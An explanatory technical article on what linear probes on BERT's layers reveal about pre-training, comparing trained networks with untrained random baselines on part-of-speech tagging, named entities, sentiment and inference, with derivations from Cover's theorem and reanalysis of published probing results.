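# What linear probes on BERT's layers show about pre-training: part-of-speech tags, named entities, sentiment and inference compared with an untrained network

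## BERT, linear probes and the untrained comparison

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. It turns each word of an English text into a list of numbers, and it learned to do this in pre-training, mainly by guessing hidden words. The training text had no labels marking words as nouns, names as companies or reviews as favourable. Researchers nonetheless found that a linear probe, a very simple classifier, could often recover such labels from BERT's numbers. The same kind of classifier also beats chance on an untrained copy of BERT with random weights, so a probe's success on BERT is not enough to show that BERT learned grammar and meaning from raw text. Any contribution from pre-training must appear in the difference between the probe's results on the two networks, here called the gap.

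Google has not changed the BERT weights it released in 2018, so measurements from 2019 and 2025 are of the same model if they use the same version. BERT comes in one version that keeps capital letters and another that drops them, and studies differ in which they use.

### The network

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. Most probing work uses the smaller, BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is one token, while "flightless" is split into "flight" and "less". Every input begins with a special classification token, CLS.

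BERT looks up three vectors of 768 numbers for each token and adds them. One vector represents the token itself, one its position in the input, and one the sentence it is in, since an input can contain two sentences. The sum is the input embedding, or layer 0. The token vector for "bank" is the same in "river bank" and "bank loan".

Twelve hidden layers then revise the vectors in turn. Each layer first applies self-attention, which computes for every token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the input, to the left and to the right. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step throws away the vector it receives. Each computes a change, adds it to the old vector and rescales the result, which the overview *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) writes as

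output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)).

The "x +" is a residual connection. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture BERT uses, with one around each of the two steps in every layer. Because of these connections, a token's embedding still contributes to its vector after twelve layers, whether the weights are trained or random. A full pass produces thirteen vectors for each token, one for layer 0 and one for each hidden layer, and a probe can use any of them.

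### The two training tasks

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion words from English Wikipedia, going through the full text about forty times.

BERT's main pre-training task is masked language modelling. A program selects 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaces 80 percent of those with a special mask token and 10 percent with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10 percent unchanged. If "hairy" is selected in "my dog is hairy", the network usually receives a mask in the fourth position, but sometimes receives "my dog is apple" or the original sentence, and the right answer is "hairy" in every case. The last layer's vector at that position feeds an output layer that gives a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the original token.

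The 20 percent of selected tokens that are not replaced by a mask matter for probing, because ordinary text contains no masks and a network that made predictions only at masks would be poorly suited to it. Devlin and colleagues argue that, since BERT may have to predict any ordinary-looking token, it has to keep a context-dependent representation of every token.

The other task is next-sentence prediction. BERT receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source. In half the cases it did, and in the other half the second stretch comes from a random place in the corpus. For example, "he bought a gallon of milk" is labelled as following "the man went to the store", while a line about penguins is labelled as random. BERT makes this prediction from the last layer's CLS vector, and by the end of training it was right 97 to 98 percent of the time.

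Both tasks have right answers, so in one sense BERT did train on labels. But a program took those answers from the text itself, using the original word or the original order, and nobody annotated anything. People wrote the books and the encyclopedia, so the data reflects how they use nouns, names and insults, but it has no labels from an annotator's scheme, such as "verb" or "organisation". Next-sentence prediction comes closest to an annotated task, since Devlin and colleagues added it partly with inference between sentences in mind, which is one of the four tasks below.

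### The linear probe

Engineers usually adapt BERT to a new task by fine-tuning, which changes all its weights. This works well for products but makes it hard to tell what the network had already learned in pre-training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher runs labelled text through the network, collects the vectors from one layer, and trains a separate classifier, called a probing classifier, to predict the label from the vector.

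Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, give the linear version as

p = softmax(Wh + b).

The frozen vector h has 768 numbers. W is a table of weights with one row of 768 for each label, and b holds one offset per label. Wh + b gives one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Training changes only W and b, which together hold 17 × 768 + 17 = 13,073 numbers for 17 part-of-speech labels, while BERT's 110 million parameters stay fixed. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

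Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, use a linear probe to find out what information is easy to extract. The probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, so it cannot apply a rule under which one number counts only when another is high. A larger classifier could work out the label itself, and we would then learn less about BERT from its success.

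For token tasks, the probe receives one vector per token. When a word is split into several pieces, Devlin and colleagues use the first piece's vector for entity tagging, while other researchers average the vectors of all the pieces. Sentence tasks need a single vector for the whole input, either the average of all the token vectors (mean pooling) or the CLS vector. The choice affects the result. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, because it was trained with next-sentence prediction. A CLS probe may therefore score low even when the token vectors contain the relevant information.

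Belinkov traces the method in language research to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word vectors. Alain and Bengio applied it to the layers of image classifiers, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In one of these classifiers, ResNet-50, the probe's error fell almost continuously from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block they measured.

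Separability rises with depth even though no layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the same picture printed as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the danger in time to run. Layers change how usable the information is, and a linear probe measures one kind of usability.

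Alain and Bengio's finding does not carry over to BERT, because they probed for the same labels their networks were trained to predict. The last layer of such a network feeds a linear classifier, so training directly improves how well that layer separates the classes, and earlier layers improve as a by-product. BERT's training prepares its last layer to predict words, which does not require verbs and nouns to become easier to separate linearly with each layer.

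Alain and Bengio also encountered the difficulty with untrained networks. The random layers of a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent.

### The four tasks

Part-of-speech tagging assigns a grammatical category to each token. In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", "heads" is a verb, but in other sentences it might be a plural noun. Liu and colleagues use two standard collections of tagged English, the Penn Treebank and the English Web Treebank.

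The same sentence can illustrate named entity recognition. It comes from Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, which labels "U.N." as an organisation, "Ekeus" as a person and "Baghdad" as a location. A fourth type covers miscellaneous names, and every other token is labelled O, for outside. Annotators in Antwerp marked the entities by hand in Reuters news stories, whereas an automatic tagger produced the part-of-speech tags in the same files. Most words in a news story aren't part of a name, so a system could label every token O and still have high accuracy. The usual score is therefore F1, which combines the share of proposed entities that are correct with the share of real entities that the system finds.

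Sentiment classification gives one label to a whole text. For example, "The jokes fall flat and the plot never starts" would count as negative. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences from film reviews with human judgements of their sentiment. The film site IMDb is another common source.

In natural language inference, each label describes a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the 433,000 pairs of MultiNLI by showing people a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind. For example, the premise that an air traffic controller "received a third transmission" from a flight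 entails the hypothesis that the controller got that transmission. For the test and development pairs, four more people then judged each pair, and the majority label became the official one. Individual labels matched the official one 88.7 percent of the time. In one pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. The official label is neutral, but one annotator chose entailment.

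### Separable points and correct predictions

Papers on probing often call a label "linearly separable" in a layer, and they use the phrase in two senses. In the strict sense, it describes a fixed set of labelled points. The probe switches from label j to label k where their scores tie, which is the flat surface (w_j − w_k)·h + b_j − b_k = 0 in 768-dimensional space, with w_j and w_k the rows of W for the two labels. The points are separable if such surfaces can sort them all without error. Separating a small set of points is trivial, because a flat surface in 768 dimensions can divide 769 points in general position into any two groups, even if the labels are assigned at random.

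In loose use, "linearly separable" means that a linear probe scores well on examples outside its training set. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured both strict separability and accuracy on new examples, and found that neither guarantees the other. BERT-base's last layer strictly separates all 17 part-of-speech labels, yet a classifier trained on it got 93.39 percent of test words right. The smallest BERT they studied, with two layers and 128 numbers per token, strictly separates the semantic roles of prepositions, but the classifier reached only 58.38 percent on new cases. The same model fails to strictly separate the part-of-speech labels, yet the classifier reached 90.76 percent on them. Zhou and Srikumar used a small two-layer neural network for these scores, so a linear probe's figures would differ somewhat, but the conclusion still holds.

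### The baselines

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with a weaker network's score. The simplest baseline is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. For MultiNLI, it is 36.5 percent on text from the same sources as the training data and 35.6 percent on text from other sources. It requires no network and is easy to beat because it ignores the input.

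The fully random baseline keeps BERT's architecture but sets every weight, including the embeddings, to a random value. The researcher then trains a new probe on the resulting vectors. Each word still has the same embedding wherever it occurs, which helps the probe. The random-layers baseline keeps the pre-trained embeddings and randomises only the twelve layers above them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for comparing trained networks with untrained ones. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper argues that measuring a probe against random guessing confuses structure the model computes with structure already present in the input. A single random network may also be unrepresentative, so the paper's BERT experiments repeat the measurement on 100 of them.

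*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It tests the multilingual version of BERT on 247 tasks about word forms, such as case and tense, in many languages. The main probe has a small hidden layer and takes a weighted sum of all BERT's layers, though linear probes did about as well on the trained network.

| Network under the probe | Average accuracy (%) | Pre-trained network's lead (points) |
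|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 90.4 | – |
| Random layers, pre-trained embeddings | 73.5 | 16.9 |
| Fully random | 67.0 | 23.4 |
| None (majority label) | 41.0 | 49.4 |

A linear probe on pre-trained BERT scores 49 points above the majority baseline. A probe on an untrained network achieves more than half of that gain, so the comparison with the majority baseline overstates the effect of pre-training.

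Comparing the full pre-trained network with random layers overstates what the trained layers add to the trained embeddings, because random layers made the embeddings harder to use. A probe on the embeddings alone (layer 0) scored about 80 percent, so the full network's lead over them is nearer 10 points than 17. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found the same kind of loss in Pythia-160m, a small text-generating model, when probing for the locations of places. The probe explained about 45 percent of the variation from the embeddings and about 38 percent after the embeddings had passed through random layers.

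## Why an untrained transformer scores above chance

On the 247 multilingual tasks, a probe on a fully random BERT scored 67.0 percent, against 41.0 percent for the majority baseline. The network had learned nothing from text, so the 26-point gain must come from the input words, the architecture and the probe, which is the only part trained on labels. A probe does better on new examples because it can memorise each word's usual label and because random layers give similar texts similar representations. Points are also easier to separate in many dimensions, so a probe can fit its training set perfectly even when the labels are meaningless.

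### A table from words to labels

An untrained BERT has a random vector of 768 numbers for each entry in its vocabulary. The vector for "dog" is no closer to the vector for "cat" than to the vector for "of", but it is the same vector wherever "dog" occurs. A probe trained on a few examples of "dog" labelled "noun" can learn to predict "noun" whenever that vector appears. In effect, it learns a table of each word's usual label.

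A linear probe has only one row of 768 weights per label, but it can imitate a lookup table because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. If every vector has length 1, the dot product of two unrelated vectors is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in size. Suppose the row for "noun" is the sum of the vectors for 100 nouns, including "dog". In the row's product with the vector for "dog", that word's own vector contributes 1, and the other 99 contribute accidental terms that partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.36 in size. The row's product with a verb's vector has only accidental terms. Training the probe does better than this sum because it can adjust the row to reduce the overlaps.

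This explains layer 0. In the layers above it, part of the word's vector remains because residual connections carry it upward through all twelve random layers. As a rough estimate, suppose each of the 24 steps (two per layer) adds a random change one third as long as the vector it receives. Rescaling then shrinks the old part by a factor of √0.9 each time, so after 24 steps the final vector's cosine similarity with the original embedding is 0.9¹², or about 0.28. This is about eight times the typical overlap between unrelated vectors. More of the word's identity remains than this estimate suggests, because the feed-forward step applies the same fixed function to every token and so changes all occurrences of "dog" in much the same way.

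The table holds one answer per word, so if "heads" is usually a plural noun in the training data, the probe will probably get "Ekeus heads for Baghdad" wrong. It also has no entry for words that weren't in the probe's training data. Their vectors are random, so the probe can't use them to predict labels, which is why untrained networks do worse on test sets that leave out familiar words. Word pieces reduce this problem, since a new word may end in a familiar piece such as "less".

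### Averages of random vectors

For a whole text, mean pooling over layer 0 of an untrained BERT gives

v = (1/T) E c,

where T is the number of tokens, c is a list of 30,000 counts showing how often each vocabulary entry occurs, and E is the table of random embeddings, with 768 rows and one column per entry. The position vectors add a term that depends only on the text's length. Language researchers call c a bag of words, because it records which words occur but not their order. Multiplying it by E squeezes 30,000 numbers into 768, an operation known as random projection.

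William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that random projection can roughly preserve distances. The squared distance between two texts' pooled vectors is roughly proportional to the squared distance between their word frequencies, with a typical error of √(2/768), or about 5 percent. A thousand texts form about half a million pairs, and the largest error among them will usually be only about 25 percent. Two reviews that share most of their words therefore stay close, and a probe that learns to label one will tend to label the other the same way.

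The linear probe scores a text by averaging the scores of its words. This is because the product of a weight row w with the pooled vector v equals the average of w's products with the token embeddings. In "The jokes fall flat and the plot never starts", a trained probe might give "flat" and "never" scores that favour the negative label. The probe is therefore a compressed bag-of-words classifier, since it has only 768 weights per label and cannot set 30,000 word scores independently. This also explains why sentence encoders with random weights can do fairly well on sentiment. Word order is lost at this layer, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same pooled vector.

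The random layers above lose less information than one might expect. With small random weights, self-attention weights all tokens about equally, so it adds roughly the sentence's average to every token's vector. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a theorem that a linear transformation does not affect whether two sets of points are linearly separable. This holds when the transformation is invertible, because the probe's weights can absorb the inverse, and a random square matrix is almost certainly invertible. A projection from 30,000 dimensions to 768 is not invertible, so it can destroy separability but cannot create it.

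Only the non-linear parts of a random layer can make a label easier for a linear probe to predict. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a larger network is more likely to increase separability. Random layers helped in Alain and Bengio's digit network, but in multilingual BERT they made the pre-trained embeddings harder to use.

### Separating points in 768 dimensions

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of the possible ways to divide a set of points into two groups a flat surface can achieve. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) sets out the argument, which adds the points one at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that some flat surface separates. If a separating surface can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, and the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a surface through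 a given point costs one dimension of freedom, so the number of labellings that double equals the count for the same points in one dimension fewer. With C(n, p) for the number of separable labellings of p points in n dimensions, by surfaces through the origin,

C(n, p + 1) = C(n, p) + C(n − 1, p).

A probe's bias, the offset b, frees the surface from the origin and acts as one extra dimension. For m points with 768 features and a bias, the solution is

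2 × [ (m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose 768) ],

where "a choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of a. There are 2^m possible labellings. Dividing by that total gives the share that a linear probe can fit without error, which equals the chance that m − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most 768 heads.

| Points | Coin tosses | Share of labellings that are separable |
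|---|---|---|
| 769 | 768 | all |
| 900 | 899 | all but fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1,400 | 1,399 | 99.99% |
| 1,538 | 1,537 | exactly half |
| 1,700 | 1,699 | 0.004% |

With 1,538 points there are 1,537 tosses, and "at most 768 heads" is exactly as likely as "at least 769". With 900 points, about 450 heads are likely, and 769 or more are extremely unlikely. The share of labelings that can be separated falls from nearly all to nearly none over only a few hundred points. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) derives the same threshold another way, showing that as randomly labeled points are added, they remain separable on average until their number is twice the dimension. Counting the bias as a dimension, that is 2 × 769 = 1,538 points.

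If a researcher trains an unrestricted linear probe on 900 sentences and it labels all 900 correctly, this is no evidence that the network has learned any structure, because the probe could almost certainly have fitted coin-toss labels just as well. It could also have done so on an untrained network, provided that the 900 vectors were in general position.

Cover's result does not by itself explain good accuracy on new examples, since a surface fitted to arbitrary labels can't predict the label of a new point. But it does limit the size of the word table a linear probe can hold. If each distinct word is one point with a random vector, and the table gives an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for each word (noun or not, say), the probe can hold around 1,500 words without error. Real vocabularies are larger, but common words make up most of any running text, so a probe can get many rare words wrong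 with little effect on its accuracy.

### When the points are not in general position

In 768 dimensions, points are in general position if no hyperplane passes through more than 768 of them, just as points in a plane are in general position if no line passes through more than two. Vectors drawn independently from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability 1, but vectors from real text often don't.

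Strict separability fails most plainly at layer 0. If "heads" is the fourth token in two sentences, a verb in one and a noun in the other, its layer-0 vector is the same in both, so no classifier can separate even these two examples. Changing the word's position changes the vector but doesn't remove the problem, because a linear score for the sum of a word vector and a position vector is the word's score plus the position's score. A linear probe therefore cannot learn that "heads" is a noun in fourth place and a verb in fifth while "runs" is a verb in fourth place and a noun in fifth. From layer 1 upward, self-attention mixes in the surrounding words, and even random weights will usually pull the two occurrences of "heads" slightly apart, so strict separability can rise without any training.

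A subtler failure occurs when the vectors vary in fewer than 768 directions. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that Cover's theorem then applies with the smaller number in place of 768. With only 300 directions, the halfway point drops from 1,538 points to 602.

Such failures can only reduce the number of separable labellings, so the formula is an upper limit for any set of points. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states this limit for the version with a bias. It is therefore unremarkable for a small training set to be separable, but a separable set much larger than the threshold needs an explanation.

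### How often trained models separate the labels

*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) tests whether labels are separable without training a probe. It starts with every training point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters that share a label. It uses a linear program to reject any merger that would overlap a cluster with a different label. If the process ends with one cluster per label, flat surfaces can separate the labels. This was true for 24 of the 25 combinations of five models and five tasks. The exception was RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, on part-of-speech tagging. It ended with 1,487 clusters for 17 labels, although a linear classifier still fitted 99.97 percent of the training words.

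The part-of-speech training set has 16,860 words, more than ten times Cover's halfway point. If the labels were random, the chance of linearly separating that many words into even two groups would be less than one in 10³⁷⁰⁰. BERT's vectors must therefore be related to the labels, but pre-training may not be the reason. Many of the words are repeats, usually with the same label, and an untrained network also keeps repeats of a word close together. Zhou and Srikumar did not run their test on an untrained network, so their counts don't show how much pre-training contributed.

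Separability alone is a poor predictor of accuracy on new examples, and Zhou and Srikumar found the distance between clusters more informative. Fine-tuning BERT for part-of-speech tagging raised the smallest distance between two labels from 0.30 to 0.77, and the best accuracy rose from 93.6 to 95.95 percent. The labels were already separable before fine-tuning, so a test for separability alone could not have detected any improvement.

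In *RAPTOR*, a study of logistic probes on current language models, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested every layer of a 28-layer model on six datasets with two labels each, such as sarcastic and sincere headlines. A linear classifier fitted the training set without error in 152 of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset, or 90.5 percent. The number of layers where it did so ranged from 22 for true and false factual statements to all 28 for sarcasm. Because the fitting procedure sometimes failed to converge, they treat the test as a diagnostic rather than proof.

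The two counts, 96 percent and 90.5 percent, are similar but should be interpreted differently. Zhou and Srikumar's training sets are too large for the labels to be separable by chance. Gao and colleagues describe a setting in which a representation can have at least as many dimensions as there are labelled examples, where Cover's theorem predicts that almost any labels will be separable. They did not test an untrained network either. Their practical concern is that logistic regression has no best solution on separable data, because once a probe gets every training example right, scaling up all its weights always lowers the loss further. They add a penalty on large weights and choose its strength on held-out examples, which improved accuracy on new examples by an average of 3.5 points over a fixed penalty.

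### Untrained recurrent networks

Researchers had noticed how well untrained networks score on probes before BERT existed. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared LSTMs (recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time) trained on different tasks, and included some with random weights. The random ones did strikingly well at part-of-speech tagging and related tasks. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, cite this result as a clear case where pre-trained networks don't score much better than random ones, and point out that Zhang and Bowman had to cut the probe's training data to see a real difference.

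The gap between a pre-trained network and a random one depends partly on how many labelled examples the probe is trained on. With a large training set, the probe sees most of the test words and can memorise their labels, whichever network it reads. With a small set, most test words are new to it. A pre-trained network may still place an unfamiliar noun near familiar ones, so the probe can generalise, but a random network could place it anywhere.

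To test the explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to identify a token's neighbouring words from its vector. The classifiers were more accurate on vectors from untrained LSTMs than on vectors from trained ones. In both, lower layers held more information about near neighbours and upper layers more about distant ones. Even a random recurrent network therefore passes on information about context, but it has no tendency to keep the useful parts and drop the rest.

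ELMo, a pre-trained model built from LSTMs, shows the same loss of word identity. Voita and Titov trained a probe with two hidden layers on about 950,000 words and tested it on both real part-of-speech tags and tags assigned at random to each word type.

| ELMo layer | Real tags (%) | Random tag per word type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 |

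At layer 0 the probe predicted the meaningless tags more accurately than the real ones, because a word's meaningless tag is always the same, while its real tag can change with context. The trained layers above made real tags easier to predict and individual words harder to identify. This probe was non-linear and much larger than a linear one, so it is an extreme case of a probe's ability to memorise.

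### Word pieces in multilingual BERT

The largest comparison of trained and random transformers on word forms is *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models*, by Judit Ács and colleagues. Its tasks cover 42 languages from ten families, each with 2,000 training examples and 200 test examples. In a typical task, the probe has to identify the tense of "read" in a sentence such as "I read your letter yesterday". Multilingual BERT scored 90.4 percent. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model trained only to fill in missing words, scored 91.8 percent with its trained weights, 74.7 with random layers over trained embeddings and 70.1 when fully random, so the pattern also holds outside BERT.

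No target word appears in both the training and test sets, so memorizing the labels of whole words would not help a probe on the test set. Probes on the fully random networks still beat the majority baseline by 26 and 29 points, probably because they learn which labels go with which word pieces. BERT splits the target words into 3.1 pieces on average, and in 98 percent of tasks the researchers used the vector of the last piece, where many languages mark case, number or tense. A probe can learn that a given ending usually means past tense, then apply this to verbs it has never seen.

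The study's default probe is non-linear, with 50 hidden units and about 40,000 trainable parameters. Switching to a linear probe changed the pre-trained models' average accuracy by less than 0.25 points. Ács and colleagues don't report this comparison for the random models, so a linear probe might score somewhat below the figures above on those models.

Shuffling the words of each sentence or hiding the two words on either side of the target changed the random models' scores by less than one point. In the trained models, such changes often lowered accuracy to that of a small network with no pre-training, or below it. The random models evidently got almost no information from context. Ács and colleagues also report that the random models' scores match those of a probe on their embeddings alone. The match is only rough for multilingual BERT with its trained embeddings, where random layers lowered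 the score by about 6.5 points.

### Whether a random network is a fair baseline

Ács and colleagues conclude from these results that random models should not serve as baselines. They argue that a probe on a random network succeeds by recognising word pieces, while a trained network holds more abstract information, so the comparison is between two different mechanisms and could mislead. They prefer to use a small LSTM that reads the sentence letter by letter and learns only from the 2,000 training examples. It scored 85.0 percent, so multilingual BERT leads it by 5.4 points, compared with 23.4 over the random model.

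Their evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. If a random network's score comes almost entirely from word identity, it measures how well a probe can do from word identity alone, which is what one wants to subtract before crediting pre-training. The letter-by-letter LSTM measures how well a small network can learn the task from scratch, because all its weights are trained on the labels, while a random BERT stays frozen and only the probe is trained. The random BERT is the better comparison for finding out what pre-training did to BERT's weights, because it differs from the trained one only in its weights.

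Ács and colleagues are still right that the mechanisms differ, which limits what subtracting the untrained score from the trained one can show. Training can add grammatical information while losing some of the word identity that a random network preserves, as happened in ELMo's layers and Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs. If a probe loses 5 points because training removed word identity and gains 25 from context, the gap will be 20. The gap measures the net change in how well a probe can read a label, so it can understate how much pre-training added.

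## Part-of-speech tags

Most English words have only one part of speech, so a probe that has memorised each word's usual tag already does well at tagging. The Wall Street Journal text in the Penn Treebank contains about 51,500 different words, and 86 percent of them have the same tag every time they occur (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). "Janet" is always a proper noun, and "hesitantly" is always an adverb. The percentage is slightly inflated, because a word that occurs only once can't have two tags. But English also limits which tags a word can have. Function words such as "of" belong to small classes that rarely gain members, and an ending such as "-ly" determines the part of speech of many longer words.

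The ambiguous words make up only 14 percent of the vocabulary but 55 percent of the running text, because most of them are common. "Back" has six tags, including adjective in "a back seat", verb in "back the bill" and adverb in "twenty-one back then". Even so, an ambiguous word usually has one main tag. "A" is almost always a determiner, though it can also be the name of a letter. A rule that gives each word its most frequent tag from the training data gets about 92 percent of the Wall Street Journal test words right. If it makes almost no mistakes on the unambiguous words, it must be right on roughly 85 percent of the ambiguous ones.

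People and the best taggers are about 97 percent accurate, so context can add only about 5 points to the accuracy of a table that lists every word's usual tag. Giving each word its usual tag is about 90 percent accurate on known words but about 50 percent on unknown ones, according to course slides from the University of Washington. A network can therefore help a tagger by using context to tag words like "back" and by making better guesses about new words.

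### "Met" as a museum and as a verb

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, use the example "The Met is closing soon", where "Met" is a noun that refers to a museum. In "Met by reporters at the airport, the minister said nothing", the same capitalised form is a verb. If a probe's training data contained "Met" only as a verb, then at layer 0, which contains no information about the surrounding words, the probe would almost certainly label the museum's name as a verb too.

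The probe can correctly tag "Met" when it means the museum only if "The" and "is" have changed the word's vector in a way the probe can use. A trained network can give extra weight to the word just before "Met", and can make similar changes to the vectors of words that follow "the", "a" or "this". The probe can learn to recognise that change from thousands of other nouns and then use it to tag "Met".

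An untrained network also mixes "The" into the vector for "Met", but its attention is nearly uniform, so "The" shifts the vectors for "Met", "is" and "closing" by about the same amount. A probe might detect that the sentence contains "The" but would have trouble telling which word follows it. The shift caused by "the" also doesn't resemble the shift caused by "a", so the probe would have to learn each separately.

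A probe that labels this "Met" a noun, given only its vector, has probably used context. But most nouns in a test set also appeared as nouns in the probe's training data, and labeling those correctly is not evidence that the probe used context. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's experiment removes those words.

### Taking out the words a probe can memorise

Ray Choudhury and Kalra study 17 datasets used in edge probing, in which a probe classifies a span of text from the vectors inside it. Three of these, the English Web Treebank, the Penn Treebank and OntoNotes, are for part-of-speech tagging, where the span is a single word. They use the cased version of BERT-base and the base version of RoBERTa, a closely related model trained without next-sentence prediction. They compare each model with a copy whose weights are all random.

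Both probes read only the last layer and average the vectors of a word's pieces. One is linear, and the other has a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Ray Choudhury and Kalra train each probe three times, with three passes through the data each time, and keep the best run. The choice of run hardly matters, since the scores differ by about 0.1 percent.

They then test the same probes on a reduced test set. By their description, they remove every word that appears in the training data with only one label. This removes 89.7 percent of the English Web Treebank test set, leaving about 2,600 words; 97.1 percent of the Penn Treebank's, leaving about 1,600; and 98.1 percent of OntoNotes's, leaving about 4,100. They expected performance to drop more for the probes on random networks, because a random vector contains little information beyond which word it represents.

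On the remaining English Web Treebank words, the linear probe is right 79.7 percent of the time on BERT and 25.9 percent on random BERT. For the full test set, Ray Choudhury and Kalra give only the relative drop,

drop = 100 × (A − F) / A,

where A is the accuracy on all words and F the accuracy on the filtered ones. Rearranging gives A = F / (1 − drop/100). BERT's drop is 15.51 percent, so its original accuracy was 79.74 / 0.8449, or about 94.4 percent. Random BERT's drop is 59.15 percent, which gives 25.93 / 0.4085, or about 63.5 percent. The table applies the same calculation to the other datasets, so its two "all words" columns are derived figures.

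| Dataset and probe | BERT, all words (derived, %) | Random BERT, all words (derived, %) | BERT, filtered (%) | Random BERT, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Web Treebank, linear | 94.4 | 63.5 | 79.7 | 25.9 |
| English Web Treebank, hidden layer | 94.9 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 31.5 |
| Penn Treebank, linear | 96.8 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| Penn Treebank, hidden layer | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
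| OntoNotes, linear | 96.5 | 62.1 | 81.6 | 17.4 |
| OntoNotes, hidden layer | 97.3 | 79.9 | 83.0 | 28.0 |

The derived scores for BERT are plausible. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of the same cased model, and the best layer scored 95.21 percent on the English Web Treebank and 96.95 percent on the Penn Treebank. The derived scores are slightly lower, as expected for the last layer.

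RoBERTa gives almost the same result. On the filtered English Web Treebank words, a linear probe gets 83.7 percent with its trained weights and 24.6 percent with random ones. RoBERTa was pre-trained without next-sentence prediction, so that objective is not necessary for a gap of this size. The random networks also show a larger drop on the entity datasets, though this is not true of all 17 datasets.

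### Why the gap grows from 31 points to 54

With a linear probe, the gap on the English Web Treebank is about 31 points for all words and 54 for the words left after filtering. The probes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of test words. Filtering removes 89.7% of the test words and leaves 10.3%. Accuracy on the full test set is the average of accuracy on these two groups, weighted by their shares, so each probe's accuracy on the removed words can be calculated from the published figures.

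| English Web Treebank, linear probe | Share of test words (%) | BERT (%) | Random BERT (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed words (derived) | 89.7 | 96.1 | 67.8 | 28 |
| Remaining words | 10.3 | 79.7 | 25.9 | 54 |
| All words (derived) | 100 | 94.4 | 63.5 | 31 |

Part of the original test set already showed the large gap between the trained and random networks, but nine in ten words came from the part where memorising helps. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that when random and trained networks get similar scores, the datasets are largely the cause, and their results for part-of-speech tags support this.

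The first row of the table is odd, however, because the probe on random BERT gets almost a third of these words wrong even though it could have memorised them. Its accuracy for all words on the Penn Treebank is 66 percent, while Jurafsky and Martin report 92 percent on Wall Street Journal text for the rule that gives each word its usual tag. That rule would thus close about 26 of the 31 points between random BERT and BERT without using context.

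One reason is that a linear probe on random vectors can memorise arbitrary yes-or-no answers for only about 1,500 words, as calculated earlier, and the Penn Treebank has a far larger vocabulary. A probe with a hidden layer can memorise more, and it raises accuracy on random BERT from 66.0 to 82.9 percent but adds only 0.3 points on trained BERT. With BERT itself unchanged, the probe's greater ability to memorise narrows the gap from 31 points to 14. Three passes through the data may also be too few for a probe to find what is left of a word's identity after twelve random layers.

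Trained word vectors without context do much better than random BERT. Liu and colleagues also trained a linear probe on GloVe, which has one fixed vector per word, learned from which words occur near each other in web text. Both uses of "Met" therefore get the same vector, but the probe still scored 83.9 percent on the English Web Treebank and 90.5 percent on the Penn Treebank. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so the probe can treat a rare noun like the common nouns whose vectors are close to its own, without a separate entry for each word.

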